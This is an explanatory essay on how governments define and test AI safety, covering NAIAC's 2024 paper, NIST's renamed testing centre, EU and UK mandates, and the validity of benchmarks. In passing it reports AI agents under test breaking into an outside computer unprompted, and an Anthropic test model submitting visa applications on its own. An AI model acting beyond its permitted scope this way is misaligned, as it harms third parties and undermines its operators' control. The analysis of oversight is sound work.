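# How governments define, measure and test AI safety, and the case for publicly funded evaluation research

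## Who advises governments on AI safety and who tests AI systems

AI safety, in the broadest sense, means developing and using artificial intelligence without unacceptable harm. Governments began to treat it as a separate policy area in 2023, and several have since opened public institutes that test AI models. Committees of outside experts advise governments on what those institutes should look for and who should pay for the research. People disagree about how broadly to define "safety".

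People in this field distinguish a model from a system. The model is the trained network, essentially a very large file of numbers used to turn an input into an output. The system is the model together with its tools, safeguards, interface and users. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI has run on several models. Someone who tests only the model may miss a danger that appears once the model can send email, or report one that a filter in the finished product would block.

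An evaluation is any systematic test of what a model or system can do, tends to do or causes. A benchmark is a common type of evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule to compare models. Many evaluations take other forms. The US government's testing centre runs automated tests of mathematics and software engineering, but its staff have also built an imitation office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They used it to test whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps) while it worked there. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the centre, described this test in a March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026).

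### Four roles

Public bodies can play four roles in making a technology safe. An advisory body hears experts, writes reports and makes recommendations, but has no power over anyone, including the officials it advises. A standards agency develops measurement methods so that two laboratories testing the same thing get comparable results. A testing institute examines particular products. A regulator can demand information or changes from a company and penalise it for refusing.

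AI safety testing is usually compared to car safety testing. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and measures the effects on the dummies. The same agency analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets mandatory national safety standards, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (2026).

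For AI models, the federal government has instead relied on voluntary agreements. Under President Biden, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with a new testing body in the Department of Commerce. In September 2026 President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact, and by early November, according to ABC News, his administration had not said how it would monitor them. The United States has federal bodies for advice, measurement and testing of AI models, but no counterpart to the highway agency. The testing body can tell a developer about a fault in its model and publish its findings, but it cannot order the developer to fix the fault.

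### NIST and its voluntary guidance

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, is the US government's measurement agency. Congress created it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. Most of its work has nothing to do with AI. It keeps official time, calibrates instruments and sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their equipment. On the topic page now titled *Super intelligence*, NIST (2017, revised 2026) describes similar work on AI: research and development, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and help with putting good practice to use.

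NIST's guidance on AI is voluntary because NIST is not a regulator and cannot fine an AI company or stop a product launch. Its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is a guide to finding and handling the risks of an AI system, and a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Others can still give the guidance legal weight. A legislature may write it into a statute, a regulator may treat following it as a sign of reasonable care, or a large customer may require it in a contract.

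Two parts of NIST share its AI work. The Information Technology Laboratory studies how to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems in general and helps write technical standards. The testing centre evaluates the most capable models, both American and foreign. The Trump administration helps set the agenda of both. Its policy programme of July 2025, America's AI Action Plan, contains more than 90 recommended actions, and by NIST's count over 25 of them name NIST directly.

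### The advisory bodies

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) under section 5104 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to advise the President on AI. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) sets out its working rules, under which it functions "solely as an advisory body". It advises on subjects ranging from American competitiveness and the workforce to whether the government's AI programme deals adequately with "ethical, legal, safety, security, and other appropriate societal issues". It must report to the President and Congress at least once every three years. NIST provides the committee's staff support and is also a frequent subject of its advice.

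The Secretary of Commerce appoints between 9 and 35 members, who are unpaid and usually serve for three years. The charter calls for members from universities, companies in different sectors, federal laboratories, and non-profit and civil society groups, including civil rights and disability rights organisations. In May 2024 the committee had 23 members. Eleven worked for companies, including several whose models a public institute might want to test, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic. One led a software trade association, six were academics, and the other five came from non-profit organisations and the trade union federation AFL-CIO.

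NAIAC still formally exists, and its charter runs until September 2028. On 28 January 2025, it voted for a draft report to the incoming Trump administration with ten priority areas, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). Nearly all the members' terms then ran out in April 2025. NAIAC's membership page, *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists only four people whose terms run beyond that date, to September 2027. If the Secretary has appointed nobody since, the committee is well short of the nine members its charter requires, but NIST gives out the current list only on request. In July 2026, NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* listed no upcoming meetings and had an open invitation to nominate members, who might "be asked" for advice on topics in the AI Action Plan.

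NIST has an older adviser, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. The committee advises NIST on its policies, organisation, budget and programmes, according to a Federal Register (2026) notice for its June 2026 meeting. AI is one of many programmes it considers. At the March 2026 meeting, NIST staff presented their AI work and asked the committee which areas of AI they had left out and how they could recruit AI researchers faster.

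The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is the advisory body closest to the White House. Every president since Franklin D. Roosevelt in 1933 has had a similar council, and the present one can have up to 24 members, Fortune (2026) reported. Trump established it in January 2025 through Executive Order 14177 (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026). He appointed the first members, mostly technology executives, on 25 March 2026. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) lists Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Lisa Su of its rival AMD and Michael Dell of Dell Technologies among them. The co-chairs at the time of the appointments were David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

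In November 2026 the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) to report on the risks of AI. Congress had included safety and security in the remit of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), and wanted civil society represented on it. NAIAC is apparently dormant, and the question has gone to PCAST, which consists largely of people who run technology companies. This changes who takes part in the discussion, but doesn't determine what PCAST will conclude.

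### The US testing centre and its three names

The US testing centre has had three names in three years.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation began as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST launched in November 2023. Its job was to address safety concerns and carry out parts of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. NIST also set up an accompanying consortium of outside organisations.

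In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Secretary of Commerce, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of NIST. The new name dropped "safety" as part of a wider turn towards security and competitiveness. NIST's (2025) slides for its Visiting Committee describe the reformed centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. In 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the consortium's name, renaming it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, as reported in FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

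The latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", in which Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". Reuters was using the new name by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

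The new term in American documents from late 2026 marks no change in the technology. Researchers and AI companies have generally used "superintelligence", one word, for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. The order instead gives SI the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, which would include a spam filter. Existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, as Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?*, but Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

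Usage since then has been inconsistent. Giella found both terms on the websites of major departments, sometimes on the same page. The order doesn't cover statutes or the states, and California's governor instructed his agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". NIST has mostly complied. In November 2026 CAISSI asked for public comment on a draft titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), where "SI-driven uplift" means the help people get from AI with a task. Yet on the centre's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the mission description uses "SI systems", while an item further down uses "AI evaluations" and another still uses the name CAISI.

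The centre's mission is wider than testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It assesses foreign AI systems for security holes and hidden malicious behaviour, and works with the rest of NIST on guidelines and voluntary standards. It also represents American interests abroad against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an unusual task for a laboratory and would be an odd one to combine with regulating AI at home.

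### The British institute and its counterparts

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It built the institute from a task force it had set up earlier that year. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute to stress crime and national security, but kept the abbreviation UK AISI. The institute too tests models but is not a regulator.

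Japan opened an AI safety institute in early 2024, and Singapore, South Korea and Canada had their own by the end of that year. The European Union instead relies on the European Commission's AI Office, which both evaluates general-purpose AI models and enforces the AI Act's rules for them.

### How NAIAC wrote its May 2024 paper

In December 2023, within weeks of the new American institute's launch, NAIAC published advice on it. Its fullest statement on the subject, *Findings & Recommendations: AI Safety* (2024), came five months later and runs to a few pages. It grew out of a three-hour public briefing on 5 March 2024, at which the committee heard two panels of experts, and also drew on prepared statements and written submissions.

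The paper credits fifteen experts. Seven were university researchers, counting Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then a doctoral student at Berkeley and a fellow at Mozilla. The other six were Vincent Conitzer and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown, Yejin Choi of the University of Washington and Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School. William Isaac came from the AI laboratory DeepMind and Angela Jiang from OpenAI, while Chris Meserole directed the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, Tamara Kneese of the research institute Data & Society and Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership on AI worked for non-profit organisations. The other two were the journalist Julia Angwin and Chris Inglis, the first US National Cyber Director.

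The panel was broad but leaned towards people who study AI's effects on society. Narayanan, for instance, had argued in an essay with Sayash Kapoor that safety is not a property of a model, and the committee quoted the essay with approval. Researchers whose main concern is losing human control over very capable AI contributed less of the evidence.

Six members of NAIAC's working group on safety, trust and rights contributed to the text: Paula Goldman of Salesforce, Janet Haven of Data & Society, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, Ashley Llorens of Microsoft, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Liz O'Sullivan of the AI company Vera. A quorum of the full committee then reviewed and approved it. Under the charter that NIST filed that September, a quorum is a simple majority of the members who have no conflict of interest in the matter, so a quorum of the 23-member committee would be at most twelve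 people. The paper contains no vote count and no dissent, so the approval is better evidence that a mixed group found the wording acceptable than that all 23 members agreed with it.

The committee reached three findings:

- AI safety has many facets, which include technical failures and also "sociotechnical" concerns, meaning those that arise from the people and institutions around a technology.
- The science of AI safety needs more empirical research.
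- Because AI systems can cause harm in complex and changing ways, the methods for making them safe will have to be robust and diverse.

It recommended that the US AI Safety Institute, which was renamed thirteen months later, treat safety as a broad field and not concentrate on one aspect. It also recommended that the federal government help build the missing base of research, with "substantial funding" through NIST, the institute, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies.

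## What official documents mean by AI safety

NAIAC urged an agency that already had a narrow definition of "safe" to take a broad view of safety. Governments have written several other definitions. They differ on which harms and AI systems they cover, and on whether they include harm that a user causes deliberately. The choice of definition affects testing, because a testing institute looks for the dangers in its mandate and has little reason to look for others.

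### NIST's seven traits

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework uses "trustworthy" as the general term and treats safety as one part of trustworthiness. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven traits of a trustworthy AI system: safety, validity and reliability, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. A safe system does not, under "defined conditions", create a situation where human life, health, property or the environment is "endangered". NIST took this definition from a technical specification by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

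The word "endangered" extends the definition to systems that have hurt nobody, such as a self-driving car that runs red lights on empty roads. The definition applies only under "defined conditions", but it leaves open who sets those conditions and whether they have to include deliberate misuse. If a company defines them as ordinary use by honest customers, a chatbot that would help a poisoner could pass.

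Many familiar complaints about AI fall under the other six traits. Security, in NIST's vocabulary, mostly means protecting the AI system itself, for example from theft of the model, tampering with its training data, or inputs crafted to fool it. Surveillance belongs under privacy, and discrimination under fairness. A program that turns down loan applicants because of their race can therefore be "safe" and still be untrustworthy. NIST warns that the traits can conflict, and that measuring a trade-off does not settle how to resolve it. Its one rule of priority is that risks of serious injury or death come first.

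The framework is much broader than its definition of "safe". Its chapter on risk defines the term as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and counts harm to individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. NIST had already included under "risk" much of what NAIAC would later include under "safety", so part of the disagreement between official documents is about labels.

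NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) may change. According to a notice on its opening page, the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST is still working on the revision. The definition of "safe" mentions none of these subjects and could stay the same. The passage on fairness, which refers to "equality and equity", seems more likely to change.

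### NAIAC's umbrella

NAIAC used "AI safety" for the whole field. The committee wrote in the first finding of its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) that "AI safety is expansive."

The first recommendation turns this into a work programme for the US AI Safety Institute. The committee asked the institute to develop rigorous evaluation standards that would cover:

- near-term and long-term risks
- harms from fairly simple automated decision systems as well as from the most advanced models
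- technical vulnerabilities, inaccuracies and failures
- the effects on society of using AI

Bias and discrimination are on the committee's list of known harms. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers are on its list of potential ones.

NAIAC might have wanted a single heading because some faults are hard to file under just one of NIST's traits. In one of NAIAC's examples, a self-driving car fails to recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians. In NIST's terms this is a failure of accuracy, of fairness and, once the car is on the road, of safety.

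NAIAC's umbrella definition of AI safety is too open-ended, because the committee lists many things that belong to AI safety but doesn't say what falls outside it. It wanted to minimise the "harms and societally undesirable outcomes" of AI, and people disagree about what is undesirable for society. Job losses might qualify, and so might cheating in schools or the electricity use of data centres.

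### Safety and security

The American testing centre moved in the opposite direction. When the Department of Commerce renamed it in June 2025, the department also published a new list of duties, which was reprinted by SSTI, a non-profit that follows technology policy. The centre was to focus its national security evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre was renamed again in autumn 2026, but its scope stayed the same. The list on its current page is nearly identical, though NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI" and made small changes to how it describes its own staff.

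"Demonstrable" reads like a reply to people who worry about distant catastrophes. NAIAC had reported in 2024, citing two of its experts, that the evidence for catastrophic risks from AI was "for now, largely speculative". Ordinary social harms such as bias are left out of the mandate because they do not threaten national security. The word "demonstrable" would not exclude bias, since anyone can demonstrate it in a hiring tool by sending the tool matched pairs of applications.

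The words "such as" leave the list open, so the centre could take up other dangers to national security without a new mandate. Which risks count as demonstrable also changes as the technology develops. The idea of an AI agent breaking into other people's computers without anyone asking it to was mostly hypothetical in 2024, but an agent had been documented doing this by the end of 2026.

In the paper that introduced its AI Safety Institute, the British government defined AI safety very broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether they affected one person or the whole world. The institute's first priorities included effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it told the institute to focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological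 weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, which suggests that the government was partly relabelling existing work.

In ordinary engineering, safety means preventing accidents, such as a lift falling, and security means stopping adversaries, such as someone without a pass taking the lift to the top floor. AI policy uses "security" in two ways. It can mean protecting an AI system from attackers, which is roughly what NIST means, or protecting a country from attacks that use AI, which is closer to what the British government meant. The US centre's duties include both.

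Neither use fits an AI agent that does damage on its own. The attack has no human attacker, and the system works as built while doing something its operators never wanted. Some public bodies include such cases anyway. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin from its cybersecurity and privacy programme, describes the incidents the agency is studying as cyber-attacks on AI systems together with harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The bulletin announced the report of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's incident planners therefore use a wider scope than the mandate of its testing centre.

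### Systemic risk in Europe and in the international report

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk" for the most capable models instead of defining AI safety. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 elementary calculations to train it.

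This covers many kinds of harm, including violations of fundamental rights, but only when they stem from what the most capable models can do. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. It picks out four systemic risks for every developer to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. Elsewhere the Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few uses and classes others as high-risk, including tools for recruiting staff and many kinds of biometric identification. So the EU covers much of what falls under NAIAC's umbrella, but through separate rules for models and for uses.

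The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of researchers under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 governments, uses "systemic risk" in another sense. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, with the last meaning broad effects of widespread use, such as changes in the labour market. The report would therefore class a biological attack planned with a chatbot as misuse, while EU law would treat it as a systemic risk.

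The International AI Safety Report has narrowed its scope. The first edition, published in January 2025, had separate sections on bias and privacy. The second, published in February 2026, concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities and has no separate section on either subject. It still covers reliability, loss of control, effects on jobs and threats to people's autonomy. Its scope is wider than the American and British mandates but considerably narrower than NAIAC's view, which also includes simple automated systems.

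### What the White House has asked its science advisers

The most recent official scope for AI safety comes from the United States. On 15 October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting, adopted its charter and agreed to commission a risk report from the President's science council, PCAST. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three areas for the council to examine: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability".

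The first two areas are almost identical to the testing centre's mandate. The third is new and could be broad. "Control" could cover an AI agent that acts against its operators' wishes. The task force's first case was of this kind. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. "Accountability" might only mean identifying which company is responsible for such an event, or it might extend to the banks, employers and police forces that use AI. None of the three headings mentions discrimination, privacy or work.

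The task force put no new rules on the agenda for that meeting. Its charter started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, and that period ends in mid-February 2027. The science council had not published its report by 6 December 2026, so its interpretation of the three areas is still unknown. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot check which dangers the framework covers.

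### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

NAIAC gave reasons for its broad definition, though scattered over several pages. Put in order, they come to three premises:

1. The harm an AI system does depends on where and how people use it.
2. A system can do harm without making any technical error.
3. Disasters with older technologies had organisational causes as well as technical ones.

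The committee concluded that nobody can establish safety by testing the model alone.

For the first premise, NAIAC relied on Narayanan and Kapoor's March 2024 essay, "AI safety is not a model property", and quoted the line "Safety depends to a large extent on the context and the environment". Their best-known example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message that tricks people into giving up a password. If someone asks a language model for a friendly email urging staff to open an attached document, the request could come from a personnel department or a thief, and the finished email could be the same in both cases. The attachment and the sender's purpose make the email harmful, and the model has access to neither. A model trained to refuse all such requests would refuse many honest users. Email filters are better placed to stop the thief because they can examine the attachment and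 the sender's address.

NIST had reached a similar view from its experience of measurement. Elham Tabassi, who then led its work on trustworthy AI, testified to two House subcommittees in autumn 2023. Her testimony, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, explained that accuracy figures alone cannot show whether deploying a system is justified, because the specific use matters and "the tolerance for error drops as the potential impacts of risk rise". A two per cent error rate is excellent in a program that recommends films, but it could kill people in one that decides which emergency patients can wait.

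Some dangerous capabilities, however, carry over into every product built on a model. If a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, a filter in one product gives no protection in another. And when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can run a copy without a filter and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. A tester can therefore see that such a model is dangerous without knowing every setting in which it will be used.

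Defenders of the premise can answer that even here the danger depends heavily on context, since the novice still needs chemicals, equipment and some luck. They can add that the relevant measure is marginal risk, meaning the danger the model adds to what a search engine or a library already offers. NAIAC noted that experts disagree about how large this risk is. The answer is fair, but it implies that the model contributes something of its own. NIST's definition of risk covers both how likely a disaster is and how bad it could be, and a model's capabilities and its setting each affect both. The premise holds as Narayanan and Kapoor stated it, with "to a large extent" included, but not if it is read as saying that a model has no dangerous properties of its own.

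Few people would deny that the second premise is true. NAIAC's examples are the well-written phishing email and the automated selection of targets in war, which may distance operators so much from their decisions psychologically that they stop thinking about the consequences. In both cases, the software can do exactly what its makers intended. People disagree about whether to call the result a safety problem. People don't usually call a telephoto lens unsafe because a stalker bought one, and someone who reserves "safety" for product defects can likewise admit the harm from AI and leave it to the police or a privacy regulator.

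NAIAC avoids this by changing what is tested. It asks people to judge AI "as part of a larger operational system", which here means the police force with its software, its training and its rules about warrants. If the force arrests the wrong people, or watches people it has no right to watch, the system has failed, however accurate the software is. This is a reasonable way to look at a police force, but it means the second premise supports the broad definition only for people who already accept that the whole system should be tested, which is much of what the argument was supposed to prove.

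The third premise rests on history. NAIAC cited the Quebec Bridge, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island without elaborating, crediting Joshua Kroll and Deborah Raji. The bridge, the least known of the three, is the most useful here. It was to cross the St Lawrence River with the world's longest cantilever span, but it fell during construction on 29 August 1907, killing 75 workers. The designers had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating the bridge's weight. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, supervised from New York, and nobody on the site had comparable authority. Men on the site had noticed that steel members were bending. On the day of the collapse, Cooper finally telegraphed the steel company's office in Pennsylvania to ask for no more load on the bridge, but the warning did not reach Quebec in time.

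The story supports NAIAC, because a perfect test of every rivet would not have repaired that chain of command. But it also supports the other side, because better tests of the steel columns might well have saved the bridge. The Canadian royal commission that investigated the collapse blamed mainly errors of judgement by two engineers, but also found that the profession knew too little about how very large steel columns behave under load. A builder needs both sound components and a sound organisation, and an institute that tests components does half of that necessary work. Three famous disasters are also a small, hand-picked sample, so they can show that organisational causes are sometimes decisive but not how often they will be in AI.

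The conclusion mostly holds with these narrower premises. Testing a model can reveal a danger, but a clean result doesn't show what the model will do with other tools, other users or a careless owner. There is one exception, in which testing the model alone does support a finding about safety. If skilled testers try hard, with good tools, and still cannot get a model to perform some essential step in making a weapon, they have decent evidence that no product built on it will perform that step. That evidence goes out of date once somebody retrains the model or connects it to better tools.

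The committee's conclusion that no one can judge safety from the model alone does not by itself justify its recommendation, because it could still be sensible for one institute to test only models while other bodies study the rest. NAIAC wanted one institute to cover the full range because of the "prominent role" of NIST and its institute in promoting common industry standards. If the body behind the standards measures one type of danger, companies will probably measure that type and neglect the others. This forecast is plausible, but the committee offered no evidence for it.

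### Four cases under seven definitions

Four cases illustrate the practical differences. In the first, an employer's software ranks job applicants and marks women down. In the second, a chatbot gives a novice useful help with a chemical or biological weapon. In the third, which happened in July 2026, AI agents under test broke into a computer system outside the test. In the fourth, a police force uses accurate face recognition to follow people it has no legal right to follow.

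| Definition or mandate | Biased hiring tool | Weapons help for a novice | Agent breaks into an outside computer | Accurate but unlawful surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST: "safe" | No; falls under "fair" | Yes, if the defined conditions include misuse | If it endangers property or people | No; falls under "privacy-enhanced" |
| NAIAC: AI safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US testing centre | No | Yes | Yes, as a cyber risk | No, unless a foreign adversary's system is doing the spying |
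| UK AISI since 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Not a priority |
| EU: "systemic risk" | No; separate rules for uses | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes, for the most capable models | No; separate rules for uses |
| International report, 2026 | Not a main topic | Yes | Yes | Not a main topic |
| Science council's commission | Not named | Yes | Yes | Not named |

Officials have applied few of these definitions to cases like these, so the entries are interpretations of the texts, and some are debatable. For instance, a hiring tool built on one of the most capable models might pose a systemic risk in Europe if thousands of employers used it and it had the same bias everywhere.

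The two middle columns show wide agreement. Every body on the list would treat help with weapons as part of its remit, apart from the loophole in NIST's "defined conditions", and nearly all would include the break-in, but they would not all study the same thing. The American mandate refers to capabilities, so the centre would naturally test how good the agent is at breaking into computers. Someone worried about loss of control would ask why the agent did so when nobody had told it to. An agent's skill at hacking does not determine whether it tends to try it without being told.

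Only NAIAC counts both cases in the outer columns as AI safety. NIST and the EU cover them under other names, and the American and British testing institutes largely leave them to others. Neither case requires advanced AI. Employers and police forces could buy biased or intrusive systems well before ChatGPT appeared, and far more people have probably encountered one of these than a system that helps to build a weapon.

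### Priorities and gaps

A broad definition doesn't help an institute set priorities. In its recommendation, NAIAC lists four headings in no order of importance and warns against "over-indexing on any one dimension of risk". An institute with a few dozen specialists can't study weapons, hiring, hacking and the future of work all at once, and the skills hardly overlap. A virologist, for example, isn't qualified to audit recruitment software. A broad definition also makes it easy for a company to appear active on safety. It could publish long reports on its chatbot's politeness and correctly describe them as safety work without studying the most dangerous questions.

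This objection is serious, but an institute can answer it by setting priorities instead of narrowing the definition. It could start with NIST's rule that risks of death and serious injury come first, then add others, such as favoring dangers that no other public body has the staff or clearance to test. A university can audit a hiring tool, for example, but it usually cannot check a chatbot's answers against classified knowledge of nerve agents. With these priorities, a public institute might spend most of its time on the middle columns of the table and still agree with NAIAC about what safety is.

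Critics of narrow definitions say that common harms go unexamined. Supporters of the narrow mandates reply that other authorities are already responsible for those harms, and banking gives this reply some support. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has a framework for bank examiners on banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. OCC (2026) lists privacy, testing, human control and independent challenge among the framework's components. Bank examiners can go into a bank and look at how it uses a model, which NIST's staff have no power to do.

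The reply is weaker where no regulator is active. In Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group and there is no proof of intent. Most bias in hiring software takes this form. A harm can therefore fall outside the testing centre's mandate because the equality agencies deal with it, even though those agencies have been told to give it low priority. Sector regulators also need measurement methods, which they have usually got from bodies such as NIST. Tabassi told Congress in 2023 that there was less research on making systems fair than on making them safe and secure.

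The word "demonstrable" also creates a problem, because someone has to look for a risk before anyone can demonstrate it. If an institute studies only demonstrated risks, the ones it never studied will continue to look hypothetical, whether they are unfamiliar forms of lost control or unfamiliar social harms.

On balance, the case for defining AI safety broadly is stronger than the case for giving one institute a broad remit. A government that counts only weapons and hacking as "safety" will find it hard to notice when nobody is responsible for other risks, but assigning all the risks to one small testing team will probably produce shallow work. The European arrangement comes closest to covering both very capable models and risky uses, with separate rules for each, but the law is long and complicated.

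Recommendation 1 had little success in the United States. NAIAC itself adjusted quickly. In January 2025, its *New Administration Report Draft* said that NAIAC had developed its recommendations to align with the incoming administration's "stated AI priorities". Five months later, the institute no longer had "safety" in its name and had its present list of duties, which includes none of the social concerns in NAIAC's recommendation.

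The word "safety" returned in early December 2026, when the White House published voluntary deadlines agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form an internal team to monitor "model safety" and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. The phrase again treats safety as a property of the model, which Narayanan and Kapoor had argued it is not.

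## What makes a measurement of AI safety valid

Testers have to turn whichever harms a government includes under AI safety into something they can count. NAIAC asked in 2024 for rigorous evaluation standards, and NIST has since published guidance on how to measure AI systems and opened a new testing platform. A measurement is valid if its result supports the conclusion people draw from it. Validity therefore depends on how the result is used. For example, a spelling test is a good measure of spelling but a poor measure of honesty.

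### From a concept to a decision

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model helps with cyberattacks. Nobody can observe that directly, so testers have to define what counts as helping, choose tasks that represent it and turn the results into a score. Mistakes are possible at each of these steps, and also when somebody makes a decision based on the score.

"Helps with cyberattacks" might mean that the model teaches a beginner how malicious software works, that it finds unknown flaws for an expert, or that it carries out a whole intrusion alone. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. If the testers don't decide which ability they are measuring, careful work later won't resolve the ambiguity.

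Testers often use capture-the-flag challenges as tasks. In these challenges, which come from hacking competitions, the player breaks into a practice machine and retrieves a hidden string of text, the flag. Cybench, one of the benchmarks that the US testing centre runs, consists of such challenges. They are convenient because each has a definite answer that a computer can mark. But a practice machine is designed to have a way in and usually has no security staff watching it, so a model could do well on these challenges and still fail to break into a bank's systems.

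The score is typically the share of flags that the model retrieves, regardless of how it gets them. A flag that the model found in an online walkthrough counts as much as one it got by breaking into the system.

Finally, someone compares the score with a threshold and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or issue a warning. A score of 70% does not by itself show how much harm a model could do, so officials setting the threshold need an estimate of the damage people could do with a model at that level. They also have to weigh the harm from releasing a dangerous model against the benefits lost by holding back a harmless one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies and governments base important release decisions partly on these evaluations, and that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's view of how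 much risk is acceptable before release.

### Validity and reliability

Psychologists developed much of the vocabulary for these problems because they faced them when measuring intelligence and anxiety. In their terms, a construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its designers intended.

Safety and robustness are both constructs in this sense. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% of the benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 27%, researchers chose at least some test items because they were easy to get. *EvalSafetyGap*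 (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports some of these figures. The review covered published academic benchmarks, so government institutes' private tests may be better or worse.

To check construct validity, evaluators can first examine whether the tasks cover the subject. For example, a cyber test made up entirely of website puzzles leaves out phishing and attacks on power stations. They can also compare scores across tests. Two tests of the same ability should rank models in roughly the same order (convergent validity), and a test should not simply track some other quality (discriminant validity). If a test of honesty ranked models exactly as a mathematics test did, it would probably be measuring general ability. The most demanding check is whether scores predict what the model later does in use (predictive validity).

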